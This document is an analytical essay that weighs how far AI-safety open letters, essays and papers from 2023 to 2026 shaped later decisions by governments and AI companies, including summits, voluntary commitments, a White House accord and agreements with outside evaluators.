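Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. An official may quote a text to support a decision already made, and participants may credit a famous scientist when a lobbyist mattered more. A match between what a text demanded and what was later decided is more convincing if the decision was unlikely without the text. If a government already had an 80 per cent chance of taking some step, even a letter that made the step certain would have made it only 1.25 times as likely, so the step is weak evidence that the letter had an effect.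 If the chance had been 5 per cent, the letter could have made the step up to 20 times as likely.

| Text | Demand | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | A six-month halt to training | No laboratory stopped, but twelve European legislators called for a summit | None for a pause, clear for the legislators' call |
| Extinction statement | Global priority for the risk of extinction | Two heads of government or equivalent read it aloud | Clear for the quotations, weak for any decision |
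| Hogarth's essay | A slower race and government oversight | Hogarth led the UK's AI taskforce | Plausible for the appointment, weak for policy |
| The 2024 Science paper | Licensing, safety cases and more safety research | Voluntary company commitments in Seoul | Very weak for Seoul, clear for one later citation |
| Pacing the Frontier | US support for international pacing tools | Quick company endorsements, then a voluntary US accord | Weak |
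| September 2026 oversight letter | Five conditions for outside evaluators | Agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI | Plausible for the terms, weak for the decision to admit evaluators |
| Containment letter | An international body and incident registry | No such body by early December 2026 | None |

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

No laboratory met the pause letter's main demand. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early version of the letter, which had claimed that it was, so OpenAI seems to have been following its own schedule. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. The signatories had also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, and no government did.

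In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, several of whom were negotiating the EU's AI Act, responded to the pause letter with their own open letter. They rejected the pause letter's more alarmist parts but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and asked the European Commission and President Biden to convene a world summit. The first AI summit took place that November, but Britain convened it.

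OpenAI did pause some model training three years later, after an accident. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The extinction statement drew more attention from officials. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute.

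It is much harder to show that the statement changed what either leader decided. Von der Leyen later proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, but the signatories had not asked for a panel or an institute. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and the published account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. All three executives then signed the statement, so they may have influenced Sunak more in private than in public. The statement did let both leaders raise the possibility of extinction by quoting experts, which is politically safer than raising it in their own words.

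### Hogarth's essay and the taskforce

Hogarth's essay came out in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023, and on 18 June the British government named him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. The government had announced the taskforce in March, so the essay can't have prompted it. The essay probably helped Hogarth get the job, though. It had shown ministers what he thought of the race between AI companies, and his views did not put them off. He was also a plausible candidate without the essay, since he had invested in dozens of AI companies and co-written a well-known annual report on the state of AI.

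The taskforce's later work fits the essay fairly well. In April the government had put much of the emphasis on building Britain's own capabilities in large AI models. Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on safety research and on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Sunak's growing interest in AI risk could explain the shift toward safety just as well. The essay's boldest idea, that all work on the most powerful systems should happen in one highly secure facility, was not adopted.

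If the essay did help, it did so mainly by putting its author in a position to act. That makes it a poor example for most scientists, who don't want a government job or would not be offered one. Yudkowsky's op-ed also got the White House's attention but led to no policy.

### The 2024 Science paper in Seoul

The day before the Seoul summit, Philip Torr, a co-author of the 2024 Science paper, said in a University of Oxford press release that it was time "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The next day, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

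This resembles the if-then commitments that Bengio and his co-authors asked for in their preprint, but the article in Science is unlikely to have had much influence on it, because sixteen companies could hardly have agreed on a text in one day. Anthropic had also published a policy of this kind in September 2023, a month before the preprint. In any case, the commitments were voluntary, so they did not meet the authors' main demand. Stuart Russell had said in the same press release that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

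The clearest official use of the article came in January 2025, when the International AI Safety Report, backed by some thirty governments, cited it. Bengio chaired that report, however, so the citation doesn't show that the article persuaded anyone new. The report also had to summarise evidence without recommending policies, so it could not adopt the article's demands on licensing or research budgets.

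### Pacing the Frontier and Washington

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Pacing the Frontier within hours of its release on 28 July 2026. Their leaders had already supported the idea, so the statement did not change their minds. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

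The US government's work on reviewing new models had also begun earlier, and the request on the statement's website acknowledges this in its opening words, "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, and in August the White House showed a few technology companies a voluntary framework for such reviews. The framework was still secret on 9 September, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). That day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than two dozen organisations on the left and right asking Trump to publish it.

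On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on his own website calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) describes a cool reception. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because of competition with China and wanted technology companies to lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He thought they needed no one's permission, and suspected that the companies partly feared lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks.

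Trump and six companies then agreed on something close to what Johnson wanted. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump described the accord as "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

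The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

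These measures could make individual companies safer, but they are not the pacing tools the employees requested. Such a tool might let the United States and China each verify that a laboratory in the other country had slowed its automated research. An auditor at each of six American companies can't provide that verification. Basu presents the accord as a response to the summer's safety failures, which explain it more convincingly than the July statement does.

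### The September letter on outside evaluators

The September 2026 oversight letter had more specific demands and came closer to having them met. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, published it on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including Hinton and Russell. They wanted every frontier AI company to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but do not answer to it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

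- Evaluators keep editorial control, and the companies do not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence, subject only to temporary redactions for a few reasons such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property.
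- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, signed because he thought companies should not be "grading their own homework". He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, that evaluators also needed protection from political capture.

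In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Amodei, Altman and other company leaders had already called for embedded evaluators before the letter, which welcomes those calls in its first sentence. Six days before the letter, Amodei had promised in his essay that Anthropic would admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the METR agreement to that promise and to the White House accord, and mentions that METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year.

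Any influence of the letter should therefore be visible in the terms of the agreements. The METR arrangement meets some of the conditions, since METR publishes its results and has close to the access the signatories wanted. Anthropic was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture had formed a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on other significant business.

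An early test of the condition on publishing evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the report had been redacted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may count as protecting critical intellectual property, but outsiders still can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

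By signing the letter, a METR policy staff member and three leaders of Transluce may have strengthened the evaluators' position in negotiations, since neither organisation could easily accept terms that its own people had just called inadequate. But the evaluators had already been using similar terms, so agreements like these might have looked much the same without the letter. The letter mentions an existing standard, AEF-1, and links to a METR report from May as an early example of its use.

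Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are themselves independent enough. Many of the Forum's twelve members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much work on AI risk, and some people are involved in several of these organizations. One signatory, Rajiv Dattani, sits on METR's board and used to advise Transluce. Another, Page Hedley, runs Guidelight and was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These ties expose a gap in the letter's minimum rules, which cover ownership, business and pay but not shared donors or careers, although the signatories also ask evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The ties do not show that any particular evaluation was biased.

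### The containment letter and the Canadian proposal

By 30 September 2026, about two weeks before scientists published the containment letter, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board". According to BetaKit, the board would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and collect incident reports. The scientists asked for a narrower body that would set containment standards and track failures, but they wanted every failure to be made public eventually.

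Solomon's proposal came before the letter was published, so the published letter can't have been its source. The drafters had consulted widely, and someone in Ottawa may have heard about their plans, but a simpler explanation is that both proposals were responses to the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. An international registry is a fairly obvious response to accidents that cross borders. The letter could still help Solomon by showing that nearly 70 Canadian signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, want something similar. It was less than two months old in early December, so it is too soon to call it a failure.

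### Vague demands and specific ones

Vague texts seem to win endorsements more easily. Two leaders quoted the extinction statement, which contains no policy, and OpenAI supported Pacing the Frontier, whose signatories disagree about what to build. In comments quoted by The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. An official who wanted to act on Pacing the Frontier would have to work out the details with people who disagree about them.

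Other people may then supply those details and change the demand. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published tentative proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* eight days after the statement. They used "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level gets built. The employees had asked for an international effort, but Lifland and colleagues thought it might be better to start with American regulation and extend it to other countries later. They argued that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less advanced.

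Specific texts don't always fare worse than vague ones. Companies rejected the pause letter but partly followed the September oversight letter, and both were specific. This was probably because a halt would have meant giving up six months of competition, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators in. Authors can win agreement to a specific demand if they choose one that companies were nearly ready to accept, but such a demand changes less of what companies do.

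A specific demand is also easier to turn into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The 2024 Science paper proposed both measures, but they are common in other industries and many people had proposed them for AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter AI bill in February 2024, before the paper appeared, but Newsom vetoed it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored that earlier bill, so the organisation behind the 22-word extinction statement was backing detailed legislation within nine months of releasing it.

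### Using several channels in sequence

Bengio and Hinton also followed a short text, the extinction statement, with more detailed ones, first the preprint and then the article in Science. The statement was a single sentence, which von der Leyen could read aloud in a speech but which was too short for her staff to draft a law from. The preprint offered them detailed proposals a few weeks after that speech, and the journal article later gave officials a reviewed version to cite. It is not known whether any official went from one text to the next.

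Amodei's essays went from general to specific in under three months. His follow-up, published around the beginning of December 2026, proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Few scientists run a company where they can test their own proposals.

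Publishing in several channels also lets authors respond to news with a letter while they are still preparing a longer article, but their demands can become hard to follow. In under three years, Bengio backed a six-month pause, a ban on some planning agents, licences for the most capable systems and a prohibition on superintelligence. These positions can be reconciled because they concern different systems and levels of danger, but an official may reasonably ask which one Bengio wants first. Authors could end each new text with a sentence or two listing which of their earlier demands still stand.
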